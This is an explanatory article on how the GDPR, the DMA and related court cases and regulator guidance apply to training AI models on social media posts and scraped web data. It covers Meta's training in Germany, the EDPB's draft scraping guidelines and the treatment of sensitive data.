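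Pesch criticises the evidence for this. The court relied on what it called sworn statements from a Meta product director, but according to her sources they did not meet the formal requirements of German law. They also covered only how the form worked at the time, not whether earlier objections had gone through. The second criticism matters because the DPC had already asked Meta to improve the form. In *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), Hamburg's regulator, the HmbBfDI, told users that an objection from 2024 was still effective if Meta had confirmed it, and that otherwise they should object again.

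An objection stops only future training, so a user who objected in July 2025 could not undo what Meta had done since May. It also does not cover photos or posts about the user on other people's accounts. HmbBfDI wrote in May that users could not object to training on their conversations with Meta's AI. Pesch found that by September, Meta stated on its form that an objection covered those too.

#### People without an account

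Joris has no Facebook account, so only Marta can object to the use of her photo or make it private. The court recognised this problem and also noted that nobody could object to the use of posts from schools, clubs and businesses, even when those posts showed identifiable people.

The judges had no opt-out to rely on, so they based this part of the decision on the risk being small. They thought a fact appearing once in an enormous dataset was unlikely to resurface unchanged in the model's answers. Meta also promised at the hearing to exclude data on request from future training rounds, so that the information would gradually fade from the model.

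This is the part of the judgment most dependent on technical facts, and the court had little evidence about them. Pesch argues that researchers do not yet know enough about memorisation for a court to be so confident. She also complains that the judgment never mentions Llama, the general-purpose model Meta was training, even though a model's range of possible uses affects the risk. She is right that the name is missing, but goes too far in suggesting that the court did not realise what kind of model it was. The court described a standalone model accessible to everyone and counted that among the risks.

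Meta has a separate form that people without an account can use. Hamburg's guidance describes it in connection with information that Meta takes from the web or licenses from other companies. The form requires more detail and supporting documents. For photos on somebody else's account, the guidance suggests asking that person to object or to delete them, so Joris would have to ask his sister.

### Hamburg starts to intervene, then stops

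The Hamburg commissioner, who advised the court, had also begun an emergency procedure under the GDPR against Meta, which has an office in the city. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reported that he intended to stop Meta from training on the data of people in Germany for at least three months, and that Meta had until 26 May to respond. noyb saw the procedure as a challenge to the DPC, the lead authority, as well, because it could have pressured it to act.

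After the judgment he dropped the plan, saying he wanted a consistent European position. Meta began training the same day, 27 May. His decision is understandable, because a three-month ban in one country would have achieved little if the DPC and a German appeal court both disagreed with it. But it left the DPC, which had just negotiated the safeguards, as the only regulator well placed to judge whether they were adequate. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the Cologne ruling "unbelievable", heise reported.

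### Does pooling Facebook and Instagram posts breach the Digital Markets Act?

The consumer association's second claim was under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), not the GDPR. The DMA restricts the largest online platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to protect competition. Article 5(2)(b) prohibits a gatekeeper from combining personal data from one of its core services with personal data from another unless the user has been given a specific choice and has consented. Facebook and Instagram are both core services, and Meta planned to put posts from both into one training dataset without asking for consent.

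The court held that this was not "combining", which in its view requires the gatekeeper to link data about the same person across services, for example to build an advertising profile of Marta from her activity on both. Putting partly de-identified fragments into one unsorted dataset does not do that. The judges pointed out that the rule grew out of a dispute about such profiles, and that individual consent makes most sense if the rule concerns one individual's linked data. Freshfields (2025), another law firm, found the dismissal of the whole application convincing.

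The court admitted that the wording does not settle the matter. In ordinary English, a company that puts two datasets into one has combined them. The DMA's purpose also supports the association's position, because the law is meant to keep gatekeepers from using their huge stores of data to shut out competitors, and a rival with no social network cannot assemble a dataset like Meta's. Some German legal scholars had already argued that the ban covers pooled training data.

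Two people who attended the hearing, one of them on the association's side, told Pesch that the judges spent three hours on this point and suggested that Meta delay by two or three months or start with one platform. Meta had cited an unpublished Commission decision but produced less than two pages of it. After reading the extract, the judges reportedly said that the plan would clearly break the rule, but the next day they ruled the other way. Judges may change their minds after a hearing, and they did explain in the final judgment why they preferred the narrower reading. The full decision, which the Commission published in June, concerned Meta's advertising model and, according to Pesch, did not explain how far the rule extends.

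A neighbouring rule, Article 5(2)(c), may cause Meta more difficulty. It restricts a gatekeeper from using data from one core service in other services it provides separately. The association did not rely on this rule in Cologne, so the court did not consider it. In a later case Meta argued that its AI is a function built into its platforms and not a separate service. That argument is hard to reconcile with the fact that Meta also provided Llama to outside developers.

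### Later court cases

SOMI, a Dutch consumer foundation, brought that later case, applying for an injunction in northern Germany on 27 June 2025. The Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) rejected the application on 12 August because SOMI had waited too long. Meta had announced its plan on 14 April, and German courts usually expect an urgent application within about a month. SOMI said it had learned the full extent of the training only at the Cologne hearing, but the judges thought the April announcement and the emails to users had been clear enough.

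The court nevertheless remarked that training on sensitive facts about people without accounts probably did break the GDPR. It also rejected the comparison with search engines that had helped Meta in Cologne. People can look themselves up in a search engine, but Joris has no way to check whether he is in a training dataset.

The court dismissed the case before reaching the merits, so its comments are not binding. MLex's *Meta AI training breached GDPR rules but German court rejects block* (2025) reported that SOMI took them as confirmation that Meta had broken the law, which overstates them. They do show that two German appeal courts see the position of non-users differently.

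The Cologne ruling ended only the urgent proceedings, and the association could still bring a full case. noyb said it was planning one for the whole EU and suggested that up to 400 million users might be able to claim damages. In February 2026, SOMI brought a collective action for users in Germany. It is seeking better protection for minors and damages for the training, and it challenges the "addictive design" of Meta's chatbot, according to MLex's *Meta faces German lawsuit over AI data use, manipulative chatbot design* (2026).

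A ruling in another case may make that action harder to win. Gibson Dunn's *German Court Rejects Collective Damages Claim Under GDPR* (2026) reports that the Berlin Court of Appeal dismissed a collective claim against X, formerly Twitter. The court held that users' non-material harm, such as distress, was not similar enough for a joint claim. The same objection could apply to Meta's users, because someone whose old posts describe a divorce has a different complaint from someone who posted holiday photos. The claimant in the X case can still appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

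### X trained first and LinkedIn asked first

X used European posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI, without waiting for the DPC's review. The setting that allowed training was on by default, and Pesch recalls that many users found out from another user's viral post. In August 2024 the DPC went to the Irish High Court. X gave the court an undertaking (a formal promise) to suspend its use of data from European users' public posts that it had processed for Grok between 7 May and 1 August. On 4 September X agreed to make the undertaking permanent, and the case ended.

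The undertaking covered only the data that X had processed in those three months and did not prohibit X from training on European posts in future. The court did not decide whether the training had been lawful. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into that question, covering European users' public posts used to train Grok. It does not appear to have published a decision yet.

The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025) says that LinkedIn told the regulator in March 2025 that it planned to start training in early November. The DPC reviewed the documents, identified several risks and made recommendations. On 3 November, LinkedIn began using European members' profile details and public posts, but not their private messages. The setting was on by default.

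LinkedIn may find it easier than Meta to argue compatibility for some uses. A member who lists her jobs for recruiters to read might not be surprised if LinkedIn trains a tool that helps members write their profiles. But a career history is much more identifying than a typical comment under a photo, and removing the member's name does little to hide who she is if the dataset still contains every employer and date.

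| Company | Which data | Who or what the company excludes | How to opt out | What the regulator obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook, Instagram) | Adults' public posts, comments, photos, videos and captions, including old ones; conversations with Meta's AI | Accounts of users under 18, though children can appear in adults' posts; private posts; private messages, unless someone in the chat shares them with the AI | Objection form, with no reason needed, or make posts private | DPC: longer notice, a simpler form, updated de-identification and filters, and a report in October 2025 |
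| X (Grok) | Public posts | Posts from protected accounts | Turn off the Grok training setting or protect the account | DPC: a permanent undertaking on data processed from 7 May to 1 August 2024; inquiry opened in April 2025 |
| LinkedIn | Profile details and public posts | Private messages | Turn off the setting for generative AI training | DPC: recommendations before training began in November 2025 |

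## What must a developer do when it scrapes posts and pages from other sites?

Under the EDPB's draft Guidelines 03/2026, which cover only private organisations, a developer can scrape public pages for training if it passes the three-step test, publishes a notice of what it collects and where, and leaves out sites that clearly oppose scraping. The consultation closed on 30 October 2026, and the July draft is still the only version on the EDPB's consultation page. *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* (2026), an IAPP commentary for privacy professionals, predicts small changes in the final text but no new structure.

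Unlike Meta, a developer that copies Marta's gardening forum cannot simply email her an objection form.

### Targeted and untargeted scraping

In targeted scraping, the developer sets criteria for what to collect, such as every address ending in europa.eu or every page in Dutch about plants. In untargeted scraping, a crawler starts from a list of addresses, saves each page and adds the links it finds to the list. It can reach a large part of the web from a short list. The EDPB distinguishes the two by how restrictive the criteria are, whatever software the developer uses.

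After an untargeted crawl, a developer has little idea whose data it holds. A developer that scrapes 50 gardening forums can open each one to see whether members post under their own names, but it can't do that for the 50 million sites an untargeted crawl might cover.

The model's purpose also affects the necessity test, where the EDPB says that narrower criteria for collecting data may be crucial. A company building a gardening assistant would struggle to justify crawling the whole web. The developer of a general-purpose model has a better argument, since it wants text on every subject. If that developer has not decided how people will use the model, the EDPB recommends that it at least state why it is building the model, including whether its aim is commercial or scientific.

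### Hiring a scraper or buying a dataset

A developer is the controller when it scrapes data itself, and generally also when it hires someone else to do the scraping. A company that buys a ready-made dataset is the controller for its own use of the data.

The buyer therefore needs its own legal basis. The EDPB also recommends that the buyer tell people how to contact the company that did the scraping, ideally with a link to that company's website and a plain explanation of how it collected the data. Because the crawl is already finished, the buyer can't set criteria for it and can only filter the data it bought.

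The guidelines do not cover data brokers that scrape to sell datasets and do not plan to train a model themselves. The American privacy group EPIC objected to this gap in October 2026, pointing out that brokers build huge datasets for many purposes and will have no reason to follow the EDPB's advice on what to do before scraping. The GDPR still applies to brokers, but EPIC is right that the advice leaves out the companies best placed to follow it.

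### Telling people about the collection

Article 14 of the GDPR applies when a controller gets personal data from a source other than the person the data is about. The controller must tell each person who it is, what it is doing with the data and on what legal basis, which categories of data it holds, where it got the data and what rights the person has. It must normally do this within a month. Under Article 14(5)(b), it does not have to tell people individually if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

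To use this exception, the developer compares the effort of informing people with how not being told would affect them. The EDPB wants it to do this for the dataset as a whole, taking into account the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards. The EDPB gives the examples of a developer that trains a model on old social media pages and forums, and another that fine-tunes (further trains) an existing model on a closed group's discussions.

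| | Old forum and social media pages | Closed group |
|---|---|---|
| People | Thousands or millions | 5,000 |
| Age of the data | Up to 20 years | The last two years |
| What identifies them | No direct identifiers | Full names, email addresses and participant IDs |
| Can the developer contact them? | Not necessarily | Yes |
| What it must do | Publish a notice | Inform each person |

Most scraping falls between these two cases. Marta's post is recent and carries a username, so the developer could join the forum and send her a private message. That might be reasonable for a single forum with 300 members but not for a crawl of 100,000 forums. Under Article 11, a developer that does not need to identify people has no duty to gather extra information about them just to comply with the GDPR.

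Looking at the dataset as a whole means that the more people a developer collects data about, the easier it becomes to justify contacting none of them. A woman whose email address is in the dataset may hear nothing because the developer also copied a million other people's pages. This problem is less serious in the EDPB's example, because the developer leaves out pages that directly identify people.

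The EDPB says that controllers outside archiving, research and statistics should not rely on the exception routinely, but the developer in its own example of 20-year-old pages does rely on it. *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), on the law firm Squire Patton Boggs's blog Privacy World, therefore goes too far in saying that the EDPB essentially reserves the exception for those three purposes. Anyone who crawls the open web seems to have no alternative to relying on it, so it will probably become the normal rule for large models.

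A developer that uses the exception must still publish the information, for example on its website. The notice must identify the sources. If a complete list would take disproportionate effort, the developer should list as many as it can, describe the types it left out and explain why. It should also describe its crawler. The EDPB considers it good practice to publish the domain names and page addresses in a searchable form, with the dates of collection.

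Privacy World describes such a notice as "addressed to everyone and, in practice, read by no one". A searchable list would be more useful, because Marta could look up her forum. But she would have to know that the developer existed, and repeat the search for every other developer.

### What people expect when they post

The EDPB thinks people who make something visible to everyone are generally more likely to expect others to use it. But it does not accept that general awareness of AI makes people expect any company to use anything about them for any purpose. The type of site matters, as does whether the person is a child or a public figure.

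The site's own restrictions matter too. The site may require a login or show a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle meant to keep programs out. It may also have a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that crawlers should not visit. The file is only a request from the site's operator and does not block crawlers that ignore it.

The EDPB gives two examples of platforms where people share content. The first is open to everyone, does not prohibit scraping and tells its users that scraping may happen, so they can reasonably expect other companies to scrape their data to develop AI. The second uses robots.txt and CAPTCHAs and states that it does not allow the use of its users' data for AI development, so its users cannot reasonably expect this.

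Neither example covers Marta's forum, which has no robots.txt file and whose rules, written in 2011, don't mention scraping or AI. The EDPB says that not having the file doesn't amount to consent. But it doesn't say what Marta can expect to happen to her post, and a developer could point out that she put it on a public page.

The permissive example is also a little generous to developers. The EDPB repeats that telling people about a use of their data is not enough by itself to make them expect it, yet in this example it treats a platform's warning as enough when the site is open. Users may not have read the warning, and the developer who benefits from it did not write it.

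Most users have never heard of robots.txt. The EDPB partly recognises this, because it counts a technical block against the developer where users know about the block. In its second example, the platform's plain statement is probably better evidence of what users expect than the robots.txt file is.

Hinfey (2026), in *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, objects to turning robots.txt, a 30-year-old web standard, into a legal barrier and warns of "accidental monopolies". She has an interest in the answer, as chief legal officer of Zyte, which sells scraping services. She is right that the file records the wishes of the site's operator, which may differ from those of the person who wrote the post. Her worry about monopolies is also reasonable, because a social network can block every outside crawler and then train on the same posts itself. But ignoring robots.txt would not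 give users any more say, and it would remove one of the few signals a crawler can read automatically.

The draft gives site operators some power over outside developers. Wouter Seinen, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *EU guidance helps clarify AI web scraping requirements*, says it contains "some important guidance for platform operators". The owner of Marta's forum could strengthen her position considerably by adding one sentence to the rules and telling members about it.

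People who wrote old posts are harder to contact, which supports the exception from Article 14. But the age of the posts also weakens the argument that these people could expect the training, since nobody who wrote on a forum in 2006 could have foreseen a language model. The Cologne court thought Facebook users could expect training only from June 2024, and forum users had no more warning than they did.

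### Why the voice tool fails and the text model passes

The EDPB gives one example that fails the balancing test and one that should generally pass. In the first, an organisation collects many publicly available voice recordings to build and sell a voice generator. It takes no additional measures to protect the recordings or to limit unlawful or malicious reuse, so it cannot rely on legitimate interest.

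In the second, an organisation builds a system that generates text, and it:

- uses only freely accessible sources where the people concerned have manifestly made the content public;
- leaves out works under copyright, unless the rights holder has not objected to text and data mining;
- limits how much the model memorises and repeats;
- restricts harmful outputs by technical means or by contract;
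- makes it easier for people to exercise their rights where they can be re-identified;
- names its sources in a public privacy policy.

The two differ mainly in their safeguards. Safeguards are more urgent for voices, because a criminal with a copy of someone's voice can phone that person's mother and ask for money. The EDPB does not say whether the voice tool would pass if, for example, it refused to imitate anyone who had not agreed. Nor does it say that a text model with no safeguards would pass, and a developer should assume that it would not.

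The text example offers developers limited reassurance, because Marta manifestly made her own post public but may have included information about a neighbour who had not made it public. Few datasets taken from the open web would meet the first condition for all their data. A developer whose dataset does not meet it can still pass the balancing test, but has to make its own case for passing.

The EDPB suggests further measures that could help. A developer can skip pages that require a login and data that people do not realise are accessible, such as timestamps or access statistics that a scraper can get through a social network's technical interface but ordinary visitors never see. It can also let people object before collection starts and keep an opt-out list. To use the list to keep her post out, Marta would have to tell the developer which site and username to avoid, which would give it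 more information about her.

Skipping sites that block scrapers may earn little credit in the balancing test, because the EDPB already expects it as part of data minimisation.

One of Privacy World's two objections to the text example is that filters on a model's output do not reduce the intrusion, because the data remain in the model. This is a good point about deletion, but a filter that keeps Marta's street out of an answer still protects her from the person who asked.

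On copyright, data protection authorities cannot normally decide whether a scraper has infringed a website's rights, and they lack the licences and correspondence needed to find out. In national cases about scraping, the website's opposition alone has rarely decided the outcome. Courts have looked at whether the two sides had made a contract and whether the site qualified for database protection. For general-purpose models, the AI Act also makes the EU's AI Office responsible for supervising copyright opt-outs. A data protection authority could still check whether the developer had a system for respecting opt-outs, which is much easier to determine than whether it infringed anyone's rights.

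### Old and inaccurate pages

Scraped pages go out of date. Marta left Tiensestraat in March, but a copy of her post still places her there. The EDPB recommends that developers scrape official or well-maintained sources where possible, record the date of collection and check random samples for accuracy.

A forum post about a lemon tree has no official source to check it against, and a model can learn Dutch just as well from text that contains an outdated address. If the developer expects the finished model to produce personal data, those outputs must also comply with the accuracy principle, and the developer should try to reduce the risk of wrong answers.

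### Do the guidelines ask too much or allow too much?

Privacy World argues that the EDPB expects scrapers to know things they cannot know. The EDPB admits that a developer may not know what an untargeted crawl has collected, but it still expects the developer to set precise criteria, exclude some sources and prepare filters before the crawl starts. In this view, developers can therefore comply by keeping "a defensible record of diligence", whether or not they reduce the intrusion.

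The objection is stronger for people than for websites. A developer cannot list everyone in its dataset, but its crawler records every web address it visits. The developer can copy a few hundred pages from a site and check them before deciding whether to take the rest. This sample will not reveal every mention of a neighbour, but it will show that a site is a support forum for divorced parents. If the crawl is too large even for this, the EDPB's advice to narrow it is reasonable, although burdensome for developers of general-purpose models.

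EPIC, by contrast, thinks the EDPB's draft should state more firmly when developers cannot legally use scraped data for AI training, which in EPIC's view is nearly always. Marta posted to give away a tree, and nobody asked her whether a company could use the post to build a product. The EDPB lists people's control over their own data among the interests at stake and warns that a model connected to a web search tool may help someone identify a person who wanted to write anonymously.

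Much of this is an objection to the GDPR itself, which allows processing without consent on the basis of legitimate interest. The EDPB could not require consent for all scraping without rewriting Article 6, but it could make the balancing test stricter. The draft lists the chance to object before collection as one option among many. Making that chance a normal condition for a large crawl would give people like Marta some of the control that the EDPB says they have an interest in keeping.

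### Italy's case against OpenAI

On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* recounts. Ten days later the Italian regulator, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. On 11 April it suspended the ban and ordered OpenAI to take several measures, including a publicity campaign about how ChatGPT used personal data.

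The Garante decided on a €15 million fine on 2 November 2024 and announced it in December. According to the Tribunale di Roma (2026), it accused OpenAI of failing to:

- report the data breach to the regulator;
- show that it had identified a legal basis for training before it started processing personal data;
- give people adequate information;
- set up a system to check users' ages;
- carry out the publicity campaign.

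It also ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. The charge about legal basis matters for scraped data too. The announcement quoted in Nairametrics' *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024) referred to "users' personal data", but OpenAI had trained the first of these models before ChatGPT had any users.

OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings. The EDPB had said in a 2019 opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead authority if a company sets up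 its main establishment in the EU before the final decision. The Garante had sent Ireland the infringements it considered ongoing and kept those it considered finished, but the judge found no legal basis for splitting the case.

The court therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), thinks the result amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. That is true of the Garante's fine, but another developer cannot cite the judgment as approval of its scraping. In Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a critic of the fine's size still considers the underlying findings "difficult to contest on the merits".

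Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, argue that the judgment may leave no regulator able to act on early infringements. The court took the case away from Italy without explaining how Ireland could punish conduct that had ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. They give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Because it has no EU establishment, a dozen European authorities are investigating it separately. If it opened an EU office a month before the first fine, every pending case would end.

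Their claim that the court erased the distinction between finished and ongoing infringements without examining it is a little unfair, because the judge gave several reasons for rejecting the distinction. The gap they describe may exist. Under the EDPB's 2019 opinion, the case is supposed to continue in the new country, which makes sense only if the new lead authority can deal with what happened earlier. But an EDPB opinion cannot create a power that the GDPR does not contain, so the CJEU may have to decide.

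### Clearview AI's photographs

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from websites and social media and built a face search engine for the police. An officer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages they came from. The Italian, Greek and French regulators each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024.

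Clearview was fined even though the photographs it scraped were publicly available. Its case is still a poor guide to training on text, because its product exists to identify people, and it turned their faces into biometric data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. A language model's developer usually has no interest in who Marta is. The Cross-Border Data Forum article used the comparison with Clearview to question OpenAI's fine, which was almost as large as Clearview's in Italy. Clearview's conduct does look worse, but regulators also consider a company's size when setting fines.

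The regulators applied the GDPR to Clearview, even though it has no office in the EU, because they treated its face searches as monitoring people's behaviour. Collecting the fines has been harder. Clearview denies that the GDPR applies to it, and in 2023 the CNIL added a penalty of €5.2 million because the company had not shown that it had complied with the first decision.

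## What if the training data reveal health, politics or other sensitive facts?

Read literally, the GDPR makes most training on large web crawls unlawful, because almost all of them contain sensitive facts that the developer has no permission to use. The EDPB has proposed a way to avoid this result, based on a case about Google's search engine, but the CJEU has not ruled on whether it is valid for AI models.

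Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal someone's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The ban also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. A developer needs one of ten exceptions, as well as a legal basis, to use any of these data. Legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions, so a developer who passes its three-step test can still break Article 9.

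### How one sentence can taint a whole dataset

Suppose Marta's forum post explains that she can no longer lift the lemon tree since her back operation, and that the neighbour who used to water it has started chemotherapy. The post now contains health data about two people. The argument against the developer runs as follows:

1. Article 9 prohibits the use of sensitive data unless an exception applies.
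2. In paragraph 89 of *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the CJEU held that if a company collects a dataset as a whole and cannot separate the items at that moment, one sensitive item brings the entire set under the ban.
3. Any large crawl contains posts like Marta's, and the developer cannot pick them all out while collecting.
4. Without an exception, the developer may therefore not process the crawl at all.

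The developer has the best chance of breaking this chain at the third step, because a web crawl consists of separate pages and deleting Marta's post leaves the others intact. But the developer has to find the post first, and searching for a list of diseases and political parties will miss a lot of sensitive data. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, the CJEU held that publishing the name of someone's partner can reveal that person's sexual orientation. If Marta writes that her wife will be home after six to hand over the tree, that is sensitive data too, even though no word in the sentence looks medical or political.

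The EDPB accepts in its draft scraping guidelines that developers often cannot tell whether they have collected sensitive data until after the scraping, and that some will probably get through any filter. But the CJEU said in the Meta case that it makes no difference whether a company is looking for sensitive information, so a developer cannot defend itself by saying that it only wanted, for example, Dutch sentences about plants.

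Most of the exceptions are of little use to developers who collect training data by crawling the web. Explicit consent is even harder to get than ordinary consent, and the exceptions for research and substantial public interest depend on EU or national law.

### Facts that people have made public themselves

Article 9 does not prohibit the use of sensitive data that the person has "manifestly made public". Under paragraph 77 of the Meta judgment, the person must have intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative act, to make the data accessible to the general public.

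Marta's post about her back operation probably meets this test if it was obvious that anybody could read the forum. Old social media posts are less certain to meet it. Until 2014 Facebook made new users' posts public by default, so someone who mentioned an illness in 2012 and had never opened the settings may not have clearly chosen to make it public.

The CJEU held that the exception for public data covers only what people make public about themselves, so it does not cover a post about a neighbour's illness. A crawler cannot reliably tell whether the person who wrote a post is the person who is ill, and the web has many obituaries, fundraising pages and complaints about relatives. Under paragraph 89 of the judgment, one such page could be enough to bring the whole dataset under the ban on processing sensitive data.

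The exception is also narrow for people who speak openly about themselves. Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion, but the CJEU held in October 2024 that this did not allow Facebook to process other data about his orientation for advertising.

### What the EDPB takes from a case about Google

Google's index raises the same problem as a training dataset because it includes pages about the illnesses and beliefs of millions of people. In *GC and Others* (2019), four people in France wanted Google to remove links from the search results for their names. One link led to an article that named a man as a former spokesman for the Church of Scientology, and another led to a report of a conviction for sexually assaulting children.

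The CJEU held that Article 9's ban applies to search engines, but only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A search engine therefore has to examine a link when the person concerned asks for its removal, but does not have to check every page before indexing it.

The EDPB thinks this reasoning can also apply to sensitive data in a scraped training dataset, if four conditions hold:

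- the processing has relevant similarities with that of a search engine;
- the developer processes sensitive data only incidentally and residually, meaning that it does not intend to and some get through despite its precautions;
- it is difficult or impossible to assess whether the data include sensitive items, and so to avoid collecting them;
- the developer takes measures, within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, to prevent the spread of sensitive data.

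A hospital that trains a diagnostic model on patient records fails the second condition because it intends to use the health data, so it needs an exception that covers deliberate use. The fourth condition involves work at every stage.

| Stage | What the EDPB expects at a minimum |
|---|---|
| Before collection | Set precise criteria, filter out sensitive data, and skip kinds of sites that are bound to contain them |
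| After collection | Delete sensitive data at once or as soon as anyone identifies them, including when a person makes a plausible request |
| During development | Make the model resistant to attempts to extract sensitive data, test it, and filter its outputs |
| After development | Monitor the outputs constantly, block any sensitive data that appear, and consider removing them from the model as techniques improve |

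The developer must also check regularly that these measures work and be able to prove it. For a general crawl, skipping whole kinds of sites is probably the most useful measure on the list. Leaving out a cancer patients' forum takes one line in the crawler's settings and excludes thousands of health records, only some of which a word filter would catch.

#### Is a model developer like a search engine?

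The law firm Reed Smith says the draft allows incidental collection if it is hard to anticipate and the developer has safeguards at every stage. This summary omits the first of the four conditions, which is the hardest to satisfy. The EDPB does not say which similarities are relevant.

Search engine operators and language model developers both copy millions of pages without regard to what the pages contain about any particular person. They didn't write the pages and couldn't read them all beforehand. Applying the ban on processing sensitive data literally would have closed every search engine in Europe, and a court might be just as reluctant to end the training of language models.

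The differences between developers and search engines are at least as important as the similarities. Marta's neighbour can type his name into Google and ask it to remove a link, but he cannot look himself up in a training dataset. Nor can a developer remove a fact from a finished model as easily as Google removes a link. A developer also has more control over its data than Google, because it can choose which sites to train on, while a search engine has to cover most of the web to be useful.

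The EDPB seems to have taken account of that last difference. Google could wait for a request, but under the draft a developer has to filter before anybody complains. This is a sensible compromise, though it goes beyond what the CJEU decided in 2019. The EDPB's section on sensitive data does not discuss paragraph 89 of the Meta ruling, which came four years after the Google ruling. A developer could argue that the Meta case was about a company that linked data to its users' accounts, which a crawler does not do. But the CJEU did not limit its wording to such companies, and until it rules on AI training, even a developer that follows every step in the table carries some legal risk.

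### The Cologne court's lighter version

The Higher Regional Court of Cologne had already relied on the Google ruling in May 2025, when it let Meta start training on public posts. It accepted that the posts would include sensitive data. For facts that users had posted publicly about themselves, it applied the exception for data manifestly made public.

This did not cover people like Marta's brother Joris, who has no account but might appear in her posts as a patient or a party member. The court held that Article 9 does not prevent Meta from using such people's data until they ask Meta to remove it from the post or the training dataset.

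This requires much less of developers than the draft the EDPB adopted a year later, in which a request is only one of several reasons to delete. It is also the weakest part of the court's reasoning on the GDPR. Joris cannot make a request about a post he has never seen, and by the time he learns of it, Meta may have finished training. The judges in Schleswig-Holstein rejected the comparison with search engines for much the same reason.

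In fairness to the Cologne court, the only alternative to this reading would have prohibited almost any large model trained on European posts. The question needed an answer from the CJEU, but the judges could not request one in urgent proceedings.

### The proposed exception for AI

The Commission's Digital Omnibus, still under negotiation, would settle much of this with a new exception, Article 9(2)(k). The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working draft from February, left the Commission's wording of the exception unchanged. It would cover processing "in the context of the development and operation" of an AI system or model, subject to conditions in a new Article 9(5). The developer would have to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data and remove any that it finds. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the developer would instead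 have to protect the data from being used to produce outputs and from reaching third parties.

An accompanying recital says that the exception does not apply where the developer needs the sensitive data for its purpose. But a recital only helps to interpret the law, and the proposed article contained no such limit. According to the Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026), Spain objected in March that the wording allowed the processing of sensitive data in AI systems in general. Spain proposed adding an impact assessment, regular checks and documentation, and excusing a developer from deletion only if rebuilding the model would be technically or economically impracticable. Latvia opposed an exception for a single technology, the same objection it made to the clause on legitimate interest.

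The presidency of the Council of the EU then suggested limiting the exception to "incidental and residual processing", and the member states included that limit in their position of October 2026. According to Cornelißen, a company may not collect such data on purpose and must delete any it finds. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

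According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, a May draft also excused developers from deleting sensitive data from a model if that would take disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model. Retraining a large model to remove one person's diagnosis would nearly always count as disproportionate, so most developers could rely on output filters once training was over. Deleting the diagnosis from the dataset before training is far easier, and regulators would have to insist on a serious search at that stage.

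The May draft also excluded data collected through prompts. If a user told a chatbot about her depression, the company could not use the new exception to train on that conversation. This limit is useful because people often tell chatbots things they would never post on a forum.

The duty to keep data from being "used to produce outputs" has to be interpreted practically, because training mixes the influence of millions of texts into the same weights, which the model uses for every answer. A developer can stop the model from naming the neighbour's illness, but cannot guarantee that the sentence mentioning it has no effect on how the model writes about gardens.

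The new exception closely resembles the EDPB's approach, except that nobody would have to show that a developer is like a search engine. Because it is an exception to Article 9, it would not cover criminal convictions. These come under Article 10, which generally allows their use only under official control or where a law authorises it. Developers would therefore still need the Google ruling, or something like it, for the court reports in their crawls.

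### Using sensitive data to detect bias

The AI Act separately permits companies to use sensitive data when they need it to check whether a system discriminates. For example, a bank that doesn't know its applicants' ethnicity cannot easily test whether its lending model rejects more people from one ethnic group.

In the 2024 version of the Act, Article 10(5) gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems, and only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must be unable to do this with other data, including synthetic data, and must delete the sensitive data after correcting the bias. White & Case (2026) noted that the Commission proposed replacing this provision with a new Article 4a, which would also cover other AI systems and models. Parliament and Council provisionally agreed on the AI Act amendments on 7 May 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *European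 Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* lists the use of special category data among the agreement's subjects. The amendments took effect in July, so a developer should check the amended Act before relying on the 2024 conditions.

Either way, the permission is for testing and correcting bias. It does not excuse the health data that a crawler happens to pick up.

### Children's data

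Data about children are not a special category, so a child's post about football does not fall under Article 9, but the GDPR protects children in other ways. Article 6(1)(f) singles them out as people whose interests may override the developer's. Where an online service relies on a child's consent, a parent has to give it if the child is under 16. Member states may lower that age to no less than 13.

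The EDPB expects a developer that scrapes data and relies on the Google ruling to leave out sites and social networks used mainly by minors. This is fairly easy to apply to a homework forum, but it doesn't cover a primary school's website, where adults publish the class photographs. The parents may have agreed to the website years before anyone thought of training a model on it, and the children had no say. A developer that doesn't need school websites would do better to exclude them too.

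## How much personal data may be used for training?

The GDPR sets no maximum. A developer may train on billions of pages containing personal data, as long as it needs the data for a stated purpose and can show why less would not have been enough.

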